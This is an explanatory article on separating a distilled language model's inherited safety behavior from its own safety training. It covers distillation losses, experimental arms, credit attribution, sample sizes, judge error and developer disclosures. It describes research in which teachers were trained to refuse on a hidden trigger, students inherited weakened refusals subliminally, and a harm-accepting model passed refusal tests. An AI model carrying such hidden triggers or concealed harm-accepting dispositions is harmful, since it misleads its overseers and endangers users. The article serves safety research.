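# Separating a distilled model's inherited safety behavior from its own safety training

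## How a distilled model acquires its safety behavior

Distillation trains one language model, the student, to reproduce the outputs or output probabilities of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to make a small, cheap model that keeps much of a large model's ability. The student also ends up with some safety behavior, such as refusing certain requests and taking some degree of care when an action could hurt someone. Most students get their own safety training too, so the origin of that behavior is rarely obvious.

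Suppose a small model refuses to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen. Its teacher refuses the same request, and its developer also separately trained it to refuse such requests. The small model's refusal reads the same whether it learned to refuse from the teacher, learned to from the developer's training, or already refused before either.

Models that acquired their safety behavior in different ways may still get similar scores on safety tests. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prepared five small models in different ways, some with a teacher and some without. Each model's average compliance across four sets of harmful requests was below 3%. The researchers then trained each model for one pass over a set of grade-school math problems unrelated to safety, after which the models' average compliance ranged from 0.8% to 15.8%.

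Knowing where a student model's safety behavior comes from helps developers decide which models to train for safety. If the behavior passes reliably from teacher to student, they can focus on training one large teacher carefully, which also protects the small models distilled from it. If it passes badly, every student needs its own safety training. Students can also inherit a teacher's faults. For neural networks in general, *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that distillation transfers the teacher's errors disproportionately, and more so as the student relies more on the teacher's signal. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, found that a student can inherit a teacher's weakened refusals through answers to harmless prompts, an example of subliminal learning.

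### The stages of training

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses those probabilities to pick the next token. All training adjusts these probabilities.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text, such as web pages, code, and scientific papers. The pretrained model can continue a document but is not yet a good assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example responses to prompts. Preference optimization, usually done with DPO, uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers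 can use any of the last three stages to train safety behavior, for instance by including refusals among the SFT examples or giving harmful answers low scores in RL.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its makers released the data and intermediate models along with the final ones. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on material chosen to strengthen particular skills, and an extension to long documents, followed by SFT, DPO and RL. Safety can decline from one stage to the next. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the smaller Olmo 3 base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. For the version that answers without writing out its reasoning, the rate was 3.0%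 after SFT, rose after DPO, and then fell to 3.9% after RL.

### Three forms of distillation

The prompt is $x$ and the response is $y$, with $y_n$ the token at position $n$ and $y_{<n}$ the tokens before it. The teacher's probabilities are $p_T$ and the student's are $p_S$. Forms of distillation differ in what the student receives from the teacher and in which model writes the training text.

Output imitation uses only the text the teacher writes. Kim and Rush introduced it for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016): run the teacher over the training inputs, keep what it produces, and train the student on that text with the usual cross-entropy loss,

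$$L_{\text{text}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_T}\Big[-\sum_n \log p_S(y_n \mid x, y_{<n})\Big].$$

Output imitation is the same computation as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so SFT on responses written by a teacher model is output imitation, whatever the developer calls it. It is also the only form of distillation available to someone with ordinary access to a closed model, because it requires only the model's answers.

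Logit-level distillation uses the teacher's probabilities for all the possible next tokens. (Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.) The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

$$L_{\text{logit}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\sum_n \sum_v p_T(v \mid x, y_{<n}) \log \frac{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<n})}{p_S(v \mid x, y_{<n})}\Big],$$

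where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $y$ comes from a fixed set of responses. Many developers minimize the cross-entropy against the teacher's probabilities instead. As Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, show, that quantity equals the divergence plus the teacher's own entropy, which the student cannot change, so the two losses have the same minimum.

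On-policy distillation has the student write the response while the teacher scores each token of it. In its common form the divergence also runs the other way, with the student's probabilities first:

$$L_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_S}\Big[\sum_n \sum_v p_S(v \mid x, y_{<n}) \log \frac{p_S(v \mid x, y_{<n})}{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<n})}\Big].$$

An example at a single token position shows the difference. Suppose the prompt is a harmful request, the response so far is "I", and only three continuations are possible. The numbers in this example are invented.

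| Next word | Teacher | Student | Share of logit-level loss | Share of on-policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cannot | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.529 | −0.294 |
| can | 0.08 | 0.40 | −0.129 | 0.644 |
| will | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.032 | 0.161 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.368 | 0.511 |

Under output imitation, the student sees only the word the teacher sampled. If that word was "cannot", the loss is $-\ln 0.50 \approx 0.69$, and it keeps falling until the student gives "cannot" a probability of 1. The teacher's 8% probability for "can" doesn't affect the loss in this example and would show up only over many sampled responses. The logit-level loss includes that probability in a single example, and it reaches zero when the student's three probabilities equal the teacher's. In the on-policy column, "can" has the largest term because the reverse divergence penalizes the student for putting probability on words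 to which the teacher gives little.

Suppose the student writes "can". The teacher would write it 8% of the time, so a collection of teacher responses contains few examples of how to continue from there. On-policy distillation obtains the teacher's probabilities at this point, where a safe teacher might still favor turning back toward refusal.

Which model generates the text and the direction of the divergence are separate choices, and papers differ on them. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) defined their basic on-policy loss with the teacher's probabilities first and treated the reverse direction as an option. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the reverse direction as the default.

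These choices affect what reaches the student. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse whenever a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. Students that learned from the teachers' text refused at most 3% of triggered prompts, while students that learned from the teachers' probabilities on ordinary instructions refused between 19% and 85.5%. Knowledge of benchmark questions, however, also passed through text. Shang and colleagues used a single teacher and varied whether the student or the teacher wrote the text. After the further training on math problems, the student that had learned on its own text complied with 5.2% of harmful requests, compared with 15.5% for the student that had learned on the teacher's. Because the triggered refusal is an artificial habit and Shang and colleagues tested only one teacher,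 this evidence is too limited to rank the forms in general.

### Where distillation enters the process

Distillation can take place within different stages of training. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the Gemma 3 models learned from a teacher in both pretraining and post-training, with RL afterwards. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4 as consolidating many specialist teachers into one model by on-policy distillation over the full vocabulary.

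Distillation can happen in training stages that go by other names, as it did with Olmo 3. The SFT stage of its reasoning version was output imitation, since it trained the model on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other companies' models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026). The DPO stage that followed used some 200,000 pairs built by "delta learning", which typically pairs a stronger model's response with a weaker model's. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that such pairs can make a model more inclined to agree with its user even when the text has nothing to do with agreeing.

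In this case, "after distillation" could mean after SFT or after DPO, and the two models differ. "Before distillation" is about as unclear, because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into the midtraining mix, so the base model had already seen assistant-like text before post-training began.

### The sources of a student's behavior

Five things can shape the safety behavior a user sees: the starting model, the teacher's signal, the choice of prompts, the student's own safety training, and anything the developer adds at deployment.

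The starting model is the student as it was before distillation. It may be only pretrained, or it may already follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Pretraining alone can considerably affect the student's later safety behavior. Shang and colleagues compared SmolLM2-1.7B with SafeLM-1.7B, whose makers had rewritten unsafe web pages in the pretraining data or turned them into refusals. Both models received identical safety post-training. After the math problems, SmolLM2 complied with 14.2% of harmful requests and SafeLM with 0.8%. No teacher contributed to that difference. SafeLM was less capable, however, averaging 27% on general ability tests against 48% for SmolLM2. Distillation can also weaken refusals that the starting model already had. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) finds this effect when students are distilled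 on harmless tasks.

A student trains on text or probabilities from its teacher, but it does not necessarily absorb all of the behavior that produced them. *SafeSteer* (2026) steered a teacher so strongly toward refusal that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The students distilled from that teacher did not pick up this over-refusal.

The prompts used in distillation affect how much safety behavior a student acquires. Mansurov and colleagues used the same teachers and the same logit-level loss on two kinds of prompt. Students trained on requests for number sequences refused 2% to 9% of triggered prompts, far below the rates for students trained on ordinary instructions. The study of prompt templates, the fixed text that surrounds each request, identifies templates as a factor that worsens the loss of refusals. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), preference optimization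 slightly lowered average safety with two different sets of response pairs, and the researchers conjecture that the prompts shared by both sets were the cause.

A student's own safety training is the safety-directed SFT, preference optimization or RL that the developer applies to the student itself. It overlaps with the teacher's signal whenever another model writes the safe responses or scores the student's attempts. In *SafeSteer*, for example, the safety training consists of distillation. An experimenter who wants to attribute safety behavior to one source or the other has to decide in advance which source such training counts toward.

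At deployment, a developer can add a filter or a system prompt (instructions placed ahead of the user's message). *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) contrasts filters, which detect and suppress bad output after the model has produced it, with training that changes the model. Tests run through a company's service measure the model and these additions together. Training can also build the effect of a system prompt into the model's weights. Shang and colleagues describe methods in which the student, running under a safety prompt, acts as its own teacher and learns to behave as if the prompt were there.

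### Refusal and disposition

Most of the figures above concern whether a model refuses harmful requests. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests the model complies with, so a lower rate is safer.

A model can also do harm when nobody has asked for anything harmful. For example, a model running a warehouse might be able to meet its delivery target only with a schedule that risks injuring workers. It has no harmful request to refuse, so the outcome depends on its disposition, meaning how it tends to choose when its task conflicts with human welfare. The ManagerBench test poses such choices and measures harm avoidance, the share of scenarios in which the model gives up an operational gain to avoid harming people. It also includes control scenarios in which only property is at risk, because otherwise a model that always chose the cautious option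 would look ideal.

Training can change a model's disposition toward harm with little change in how often it refuses harmful requests. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used 22 short scenarios to train a harm-accepting version and a harm-avoiding version of Qwen3-32B. Harm avoidance was 50.6% in the original, 24.9% in the harm-accepting version and 56.3% in the harm-avoiding one. All three complied with between 4.5% and 5.5% of requests on HarmBench and between 29% and 31% on SORRY-Bench, with no statistically significant change from the original, so a developer who ran only these refusal tests could not have told the models apart.

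Tang and Yen then distilled these teachers into smaller models from three families, using only correct answers to science and reasoning questions. The students mostly followed their teacher in harm avoidance, but their refusal scores showed no consistent order by teacher. Harm avoidance also differed by teacher in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. One student reached 28.4% with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one. Tang and Yen built the teachers to differ in disposition and checked that refusal did not change, so the experiment shows that disposition can vary separately from refusal. It does not show how often this happens in teachers that developers actually use. A second teacher family, built from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, passed on its disposition more weakly, and to some students hardly at all.

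## What an experiment needs to isolate the teacher's contribution

A finished student's refusal rate alone doesn't show how much each cause contributed to it. To find out, a researcher needs to compare the student with other versions of itself. The smallest adequate set has four arms, all built from one starting model and differing only in whether the student learned from the teacher and whether it had its own safety training. The refusal rates below are invented, and all the calculations that follow use them.

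| Share of harmful requests refused | No own safety training | Own safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Not distilled | 20% | 95% |
| Distilled | 60% | 97% |

Let $R_{ds}$ be a student's refusal rate, where $d$ is 1 if the student was distilled, $s$ is 1 if it had its own safety training, and each is 0 otherwise. The student with neither has $R_{00} = 20$, and the student with both has $R_{11} = 97$.

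### The effects and their interaction

The teacher effect before own training compares the two students that had no safety training of their own:

$$T_{\text{before}} = R_{10} - R_{00} = 60 - 20 = 40 \text{ points.}$$

The residual teacher effect is the difference between students of different teachers that remains after all have had the same own safety training. Here the undistilled student takes the place of a student with another teacher:

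$$T_{\text{after}} = R_{11} - R_{01} = 97 - 95 = 2 \text{ points.}$$

The effect of own training also has two values, one for a student that never had a teacher and one for a student that did:

$$S_{\text{undistilled}} = R_{01} - R_{00} = 75, \qquad S_{\text{distilled}} = R_{11} - R_{10} = 37.$$

The interaction measures how far the teacher effect changes when own training is present:

$$I = T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}} = R_{11} - R_{10} - R_{01} + R_{00} = -38 \text{ points.}$$

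If the interaction were zero, distillation would add 40 points whether or not the developer also trained the student for safety. The negative value means that the effects of distillation and safety training largely overlap, at least when measured in percentage points.

An interaction can also reverse an effect. *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (2026) reports an example from ordinary pretraining, unrelated to safety. Training on blended input text gave the largest gain of any perturbation when a teacher supplied the target probabilities. Without a teacher, the loss on the same text was 0.03 nats higher than with plain next-token prediction. A researcher who tested only one of these conditions would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

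### Dividing the credit

Distillation and the model's own safety training together raise the refusal rate by 77 points, from 20% to 97%. The share credited to the teacher depends on how the gain is divided between the two.

| Method | Distillation | Own training | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit distillation first | 40 | 37 | 77 |
| Credit own training first | 2 | 75 | 77 |
| Average of the two orders | 21 | 56 | 77 |
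| Remove each from the finished student | 2 | 37 | 39 |

"First" refers only to the bookkeeping. The student with both was distilled and then trained in every row, and a student trained first and distilled later would be a different model. Either order accounts for all 77 points, but each assigns the interaction to whichever source comes second. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which treats the same problem in financial forecasting, recommends averaging over all orders to remove the arbitrary choice. The average is the Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games. For two factors it is

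$$\phi_{\text{distillation}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(R_{10} - R_{00}) + (R_{11} - R_{01})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(40 + 2) = 21,$$

and the same calculation for own training gives 56. As *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) explains, the Shapley value is the only division that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total, factors that always contribute equally get equal shares, a factor that never contributes gets nothing, and the shares for a sum of two outcomes are the sums of the separate shares. Its cost grows quickly. A third factor, such as a safety system prompt, raises the number of arms from four to eight.

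The averaged figure of 21 points is fair in that sense but of little use for a decision, because no developer gains that amount. Distilling from this teacher adds 2 points if the developer will train the student for safety anyway, and 40 if not. A study that publishes the Shapley value should therefore always include the four refusal rates.

The last row of the table follows a definition from Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025). *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* defines the effect of a training stage as the finished model's score minus the score it would have had without that stage's updates. Applied to each stage in turn, this definition assigns only 39 of the 77 points, because a stage gets no credit for gains that another stage would have produced anyway.

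Zhang and colleagues treat retraining without a given stage as the ground truth for that stage's effect, and they also offer an estimate that takes less compute, calculated from records of the original training. On face images, online comments and chest X-rays, the estimate's correlation with retraining results ranged from 0.55 to 0.98. Its error bound grows exponentially with the amount of training after the stage, which is a problem for distillation because the model's own safety training usually comes later. The estimate also adds up the effects of individual training steps without accounting for interactions between them. Because of these limits, there is for now no good substitute for training the missing arms of the experiment.

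### Ceilings

The student with only its own training refuses 95% of harmful requests, so even a perfect teacher could add no more than 5 points. The drop from 40 points to 2 is therefore partly arithmetic. One way to allow for this is to compare log-odds. The odds of refusal are the refusal rate divided by the compliance rate, and

$$\ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} - \ln\frac{0.20}{0.80} \approx 1.8, \qquad \ln\frac{0.97}{0.03} - \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 0.5.$$

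In this example, distillation cuts compliance from 80% to 40% before the student's own safety training and from 5% to 3% after it. About 30% of the teacher effect remains after that training when measured in log-odds, but only 5% remains in percentage points. As a ratio, the effect is nearly as large as before, because distillation cuts compliance by half before the training and by two-fifths after it. All three descriptions are correct. The percentage-point difference gives the number of extra refusals per 100 requests, while the ratio gives the share of the remaining failures that the teacher removes. Whether the teacher's influence mostly disappears after safety training therefore depends on the scale.

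Using log-odds doesn't fix a test that is too easy, because near 0% or 100% they depend on a handful of responses. Two of Shang and colleagues' models had safety post-training, one with no teacher and the other with on-policy distillation from SafeLM as well. Before extra training on math problems, the model with no teacher complied with 2.58% of harmful requests and the distilled model with 0.16%. The distilled model complied with no requests on three of the four benchmarks, so its log-odds there are infinite. The math training widened the gap between the models from 2.4 points to 9.0.

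The easy test probably hid some of that difference. The later test also measures how well refusal survives further training, and two students could differ in that even if they refused equally firmly at first. Harder prompts, such as jailbreaks (requests worded to get around refusal), are a more direct way to avoid the ceiling effect. A measure of disposition can also distinguish students that refusal tests cannot. In Tang and Yen's experiment, two students both scored 0.5% on HarmBench but differed in harm avoidance.

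### What "not distilled" should mean

A researcher could use at least four different models as the undistilled student, which the example treats as a single model. The choice can change the result more than the teacher does. Suppose the distilled student, which refuses 60% of harmful requests, learned from a teacher's answers to 10,000 ordinary prompts. The comparison might come out as follows, again with invented rates.

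| Comparison arm | Shared with the distilled student | Refusal rate | Teacher effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched student | Starting model | 20% | 40 points |
| Trained on human-written answers | Starting model, prompts, amount of training | 12% | 48 points |
| Trained on its own answers | Starting model, prompts, amount of training | 18% | 42 points |
| Trained on another teacher's answers | All of the above, and answers from an outside model | 50% | 10 points |

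The student model before distillation is the natural baseline for a developer who wants to know what distillation will do to that model. It is a weak baseline for isolating the teacher's contribution, because fine-tuning can change safety behavior regardless of who wrote the data, so a drop in safety after distillation may have nothing to do with the teacher. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on general instruction data from which safety-related questions had been removed. Compliance with harmful requests rose substantially in every case.

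Fine-tuning a comparison model on human-written answers to the same prompts controls for the prompts and for fine-tuning itself. The remaining difference between the models reflects any safety behavior in the teacher's text, but also everything else that distinguishes that text from a person's, such as length, formatting and accuracy. The amount of training can also differ. Fraser and colleagues point out that if the researcher fixes the number of passes over the data, datasets of different sizes give different numbers of training steps. Longer answers also mean more training tokens.

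Training a student on its own answers repeats the fine-tuning procedure with almost no new material. Fraser and colleagues used this control to find out why fine-tuning weakened refusals. They had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in Dolly, a general instruction dataset, and then trained the model on those answers. It became only slightly less safe, and remained far safer than after training on the human-written answers. They concluded that the content or format of the new answers caused most of the decline, and the fine-tuning process itself caused little. In a distillation experiment, the difference between this control and the distilled student shows the effect of learning from an outside source, but not whether another source would have had the same effect.

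Isolating the teacher's contribution requires a second teacher that answers the same prompts. Both students then learn from model-written text that is new to them, and the remaining difference is due to which teacher wrote it. The researcher still has to match the answers for length and correctness, or a better teacher will look like a safer one. This comparison also misses any effect the two teachers share, however large. In the table, both teachers raise refusal far above 20%, but their shared contribution cancels out of the 10-point difference between them. A study of inheritance should therefore include both the second teacher and at least one of the arms without a teacher.

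In logit-level distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of text. The equivalent of training the student on its own answers is then to use a frozen copy of the student as the teacher. The loss starts at zero, its minimum, so training changes essentially nothing. Ordinary next-token training on the same text is a more informative control, and *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* uses it as the arm without a teacher.

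### Deleting answers and replacing them

A researcher who suspects that certain examples pass on a behavior can test this by deleting them or by having another teacher answer the same prompts. The two methods can give opposite results.

Suppose the teacher refused 500 of the 10,000 prompts. Deleting those refusals leaves 9,500 answers by the same teacher, some perhaps mildly cautious, and the student may extend that caution to harmful requests it never saw. Replacing the refusals with another teacher's compliant answers instead gives the student explicit examples of complying. If the student still refuses harmful requests after deletion but not after replacement, the 500 refusals were not necessary for that behavior, but compliant answers to the same prompts were enough to prevent it. These results are consistent because deletion estimates the effect of filtering the data, while replacement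 estimates the effect of changing the teacher.

Deletion also works well only when a few examples cause the behavior. If any sizable part of the data is enough to teach it, removing a part has no visible effect, and removing nearly everything leaves a small dataset that the student may overfit. Replacement keeps the prompts and the size of the dataset fixed however much the researcher changes. Google DeepMind observed a difference between the two methods in a real Gemini model, where changing the teacher on some small sets of prompts removed unwanted traits and deleting those prompts did not.

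### When the two factors cannot be separated

The two-by-two design assumes that a researcher can give a student its own safety training without exposing it to the teacher's influence. Developers often break that assumption. If the teacher wrote the refusals in the student's safety data, the student in the "own training only" arm learned from the teacher as well. That arm's 95% then includes some of the teacher's contribution, and the 2-point residual measures only what the teacher adds through a second channel. The teacher's total contribution could be far larger, and a researcher could not determine it from the four numbers alone.

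The teacher can also influence the safety training in less visible ways. It may choose the preferred response in each pair used for preference optimization, score the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, or filter the training examples. Filtered examples reflect the teacher's judgment even if people wrote every word of them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a similar problem outside safety. The researchers trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers, using data produced by a much more capable model. They acknowledge that any improvement may simply be distillation from that model.

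When a teacher supplies the safety data, researchers can still separate inherited safety behavior from the effect of the student's own safety training by adding two arms to the experiment. They train one distilled and one undistilled student on safety data from an independent source, keeping the prompts and the amount of training the same. Comparing these students with the original pair shows how much of the effect attributed to the student's own safety training depended on the teacher.

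Shared company data creates a different confound. If one company trained both the teacher and the student on the same collection of refusals, the two models might refuse the same requests in the same words even if the student had never seen the teacher's outputs. Their resemblance would therefore not be evidence of inheritance. The four arms would still measure the effect of the distillation step, but that step may have passed on the company's data in another form, in which case "inherited" and "own" would no longer be distinct origins.

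A distillation experiment could repeat its four arms with different safety data to check whether the result depends on the dataset. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) did this kind of check in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, a study of pretraining. They had found that models built on the same pretraining run fail on much more similar jailbreaks than models from separate runs on the same data. Because all the models had learned refusal from one safety dataset, the researchers replaced the safety examples in the SFT stage with an equal number from other public sources. The difference in correlation was 0.178 with the new data and 0.175 with the old, so the result did not depend on that dataset.

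Even with independent data, researchers must define what counts as giving each student the same safety training. In SFT, it can mean the same examples in the same order. In reinforcement learning, each student writes its own responses, so a distilled student that already refuses will produce fewer harmful answers for the training to correct. Researchers can hold the prompts, scoring procedure and number of steps constant, but the text will still differ between arms. Distillation causes that difference, so its effect should be counted as part of the interaction between distillation and safety training.

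### Prompts, training runs and judges

The 40-point teacher effect before own training is easy to detect. About 20 prompts per arm would do. The 2-point residual is another matter. With different prompts in each arm, the number needed per arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.97 \times 0.03\big]}{(0.97 - 0.95)^2} \approx 1{,}500.$$

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, so the experiment would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. At these refusal rates, the 440 prompts in the basic form of SORRY-Bench, used in each arm, can reliably detect differences of about 3.7 points or more, so finding no significant difference would be weak evidence against a 2-point effect. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the residual takes about 9,400 prompts per arm, because the interaction estimate includes noise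 from all four arms.

Giving every arm the same prompts makes the test more efficient, since a request that one arm refuses is usually one that the others refuse too. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the variance for such paired comparisons:

$$\sigma_D^2 = p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B) - 2\rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)},$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two refusal rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the arms' results on individual prompts. This replaces the expression in square brackets above. With a correlation of 0.5, the requirement falls from 1,500 prompts to about 770. Across 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard of general abilities, Kotawala found that the paired calculation needed a median of 2.15 times fewer prompts than the unpaired one. A tempting shortcut is to take the per-arm answer from a standard power calculator and multiply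 it by $1-\rho$. With several common tools this gives half the correct number.

Both formulas assume that prompts are independent. Safety prompts often come in groups, such as ten from one category of harm or dozens built on one jailbreak template, and similar prompts provide less information than the same number of independent ones. When Kotawala grouped the questions in the MMLU-Pro knowledge test by subject, the number of neighboring pairs among the top ten models that the test could not separate rose from four of nine to six.

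Testing on more prompts cannot correct for an unusual training run. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning five times with different random seeds, which change the order of the examples, among other things. In the most extreme case, the model complied with 73% of harmful requests under one seed and 82% under another, although some of this spread came from random sampling of the responses. Chang and colleagues trained 150 one-billion-parameter models and found that using a single model to estimate the average jailbreak failure rate for its pretraining data gives a standard error of 3.44 points. Averaging three pretraining runs reduces the error to 1.99. If two models from separate pretraining runs each have a standard error of 3.44 points, the difference between them has a standard error of about 4.9 points, more than twice the residual effect in the example.

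Arms that branch from one starting model avoid the part of this variation that comes from pretraining, at the price of a result that may hold only for that starting model. The rest remains. Chang and colleagues attributed 32% of the variance between their models to the pretraining run and 19% to the seed of the later training. If the standard deviation between runs of the same arm is $\sigma$ points, then even with unlimited prompts the number of runs per arm needed to detect a 2-point difference is roughly

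$$\frac{2\sigma^2 (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{2^2},$$

or 4 runs when $\sigma$ is 1 point and 16 when it is 2. The approximation is somewhat optimistic for so few runs. Each repetition should also include the distillation step, because otherwise one lucky distillation run carries over into every distilled arm.

Finally, the refusal rates themselves usually come from a judge, a language model that labels each response as a refusal or not. Judges can be badly wrong about the level. In the study by Chang and colleagues, the judge put the average rate of non-refusal on jailbreak prompts at 52.8%, and an audit of its labels lowered the estimate to 27.8%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes the measured rate $p$ in terms of the true rate $\theta$:

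$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

For refusals, $q_1$ is the share of real refusals that the judge recognizes, and $q_0$ is the share of compliant responses that it correctly labels as such. With estimates of both from hand-labeled responses, a researcher can recover the true rate by the correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). It subtracts $f = 1 - q_0$, the share of compliant responses that the judge mistakes for refusals, and rescales what remains:

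$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{q_1 - f}.$$

A judge with the same error rates on every arm only shrinks the differences. With $q_1 = 0.90$ and $q_0 = 0.95$, the 2-point residual would appear as 1.7. Unequal error rates are worse, and distillation makes them more likely because a student may copy its teacher's way of phrasing a refusal. Suppose both trained students truly refuse 95% of requests, but the judge recognizes 93% of refusals in the teacher's style and 90% of the others. The distilled student then appears to refuse 2.9 points more, a false teacher effect larger than the real one in the main example. Correcting both arms with the error rates from the undistilled student increases it to 3.4 points. Fiedler found a case on MMLU-Pro biology questions where such a shared correction reversed the sign of a true difference between two models and still gave a confident result. The hand-labeled sample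 therefore has to include responses from every arm.

### A checklist of arms and measurements

The arms, all from one starting model that the study names and describes as pretrained only or already instruction-tuned:

1. The untouched student, the distilled student, the student with its own safety training, and the student with both.
2. A student trained on its own or human-written answers to the distillation prompts, with and without the own safety training.
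3. A student of a second teacher that answered the same prompts, also with and without it.
4. If the teacher wrote, labeled, scored or filtered any of the safety data, or if the teacher's developer trained it on the same data, a repeat of the first four arms with safety data from an independent source.
5. Several complete runs of each trained arm, with new seeds for distillation and for own training.

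The measurements, on the same prompts for every arm:

1. Compliance with plain harmful requests and with jailbreaks hard enough that the safest arm still fails on some.
2. Harm avoidance, with the control scenarios in which only property is at risk.
3. Refusal of harmless requests and scores on general ability, to catch a student that is safe only because it refuses everything or can do very little.
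4. Compliance again after a fixed amount of harmless fine-tuning.
5. The judge's error rates on a hand-labeled sample from each arm.
6. The refusal rate of every arm, with uncertainty across both prompts and runs, before any differences, log-odds or shares of credit.

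## What developers' reports on distilled models disclose

A developer that distills its own models is in the best position to run the experimental arms on the checklist, because it has the teacher, the intermediate versions of the student and the safety data. Some developers compare students trained with and without a teacher, or students of two different teachers, but they test them on math, coding, general knowledge and text prediction, not on refusal or harm avoidance.

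The table summarizes six model families, using Google's *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on Gemma 3 (2025), the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Mistral's *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), and Ettinger and colleagues on Olmo 3.

| Model | Teacher | Where distillation enters | Own training afterwards | Safety scores from before that training | Undistilled arm |
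|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Unnamed larger model | Pretraining (2B and 9B only) and SFT | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | None | Yes, for a small test model, with capability scores only |
| Gemma 3 | Unnamed | Pretraining and post-training | Reinforcement learning, partly to reduce harmfulness | None | None |
| Gemma 4 | No mention | No mention | Unspecified safety measures | None | None |
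| Ministral 3 | Mistral Small 3.1 and Mistral Medium 3 | Initial weights, pretraining and SFT | Preference optimization, with no stated safety part | No safety scores at any stage | None |
| Qwen3, six smaller models | Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B | Post-training | None described | No safety scores at any stage | None |
| Olmo 3 7B | QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, for the reasoning version | SFT | DPO and reinforcement learning | After SFT and again after DPO | None with matching safety training |

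No developer in the table gives safety scores for both a distilled and an undistilled student with the same safety training. The teacher's contribution to the finished model's safety is therefore unknown in all six cases.

### How the recipes combine the teacher with safety training

Google DeepMind used logit-level distillation to pretrain all four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. At each position, it sampled 256 of the roughly 262,000 tokens in the vocabulary in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, set the probabilities of the rest to zero, and rescaled those of the 256 to add up to 1. If the draws are independent, a token to which the teacher gives a 1% probability enters the sample about 92% of the time, and a token at 0.1% enters about 23% of the time. The student still learns the teacher's plausible alternatives at each position, but the sample often omits the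 rare ones.

Google does not name the pretraining teacher or say whether it had any safety training. After pretraining, the students learned from what Google calls "a large IT teacher", an instruction-tuned model that it also does not name. Google combined this distillation with reinforcement learning that rewarded helpfulness, math, coding, reasoning, instruction following and multilingual ability, and also aimed to reduce harmfulness.

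Gemma 3's own safety training may not be separate from what it learned from its teacher, although the two appear to happen in sequence. In its safety section, Google says it used both SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback to steer the models away from undesirable behavior, but it doesn't say who wrote the safe responses for SFT. For *Gemma 2*, a larger teacher wrote most of the SFT responses. If the same was true of Gemma 3, its safety SFT trained it to imitate a teacher's outputs, so the model inherited safety behavior and received its own safety training in the same step.

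Google also removed unsafe or toxic model outputs from Gemma 3's post-training data and included examples that encourage hedging and refusal to reduce made-up facts. A student trained on data like this may be more careful than its teacher. Its refusals may also come partly from examples about factual uncertainty that have little to do with harm.

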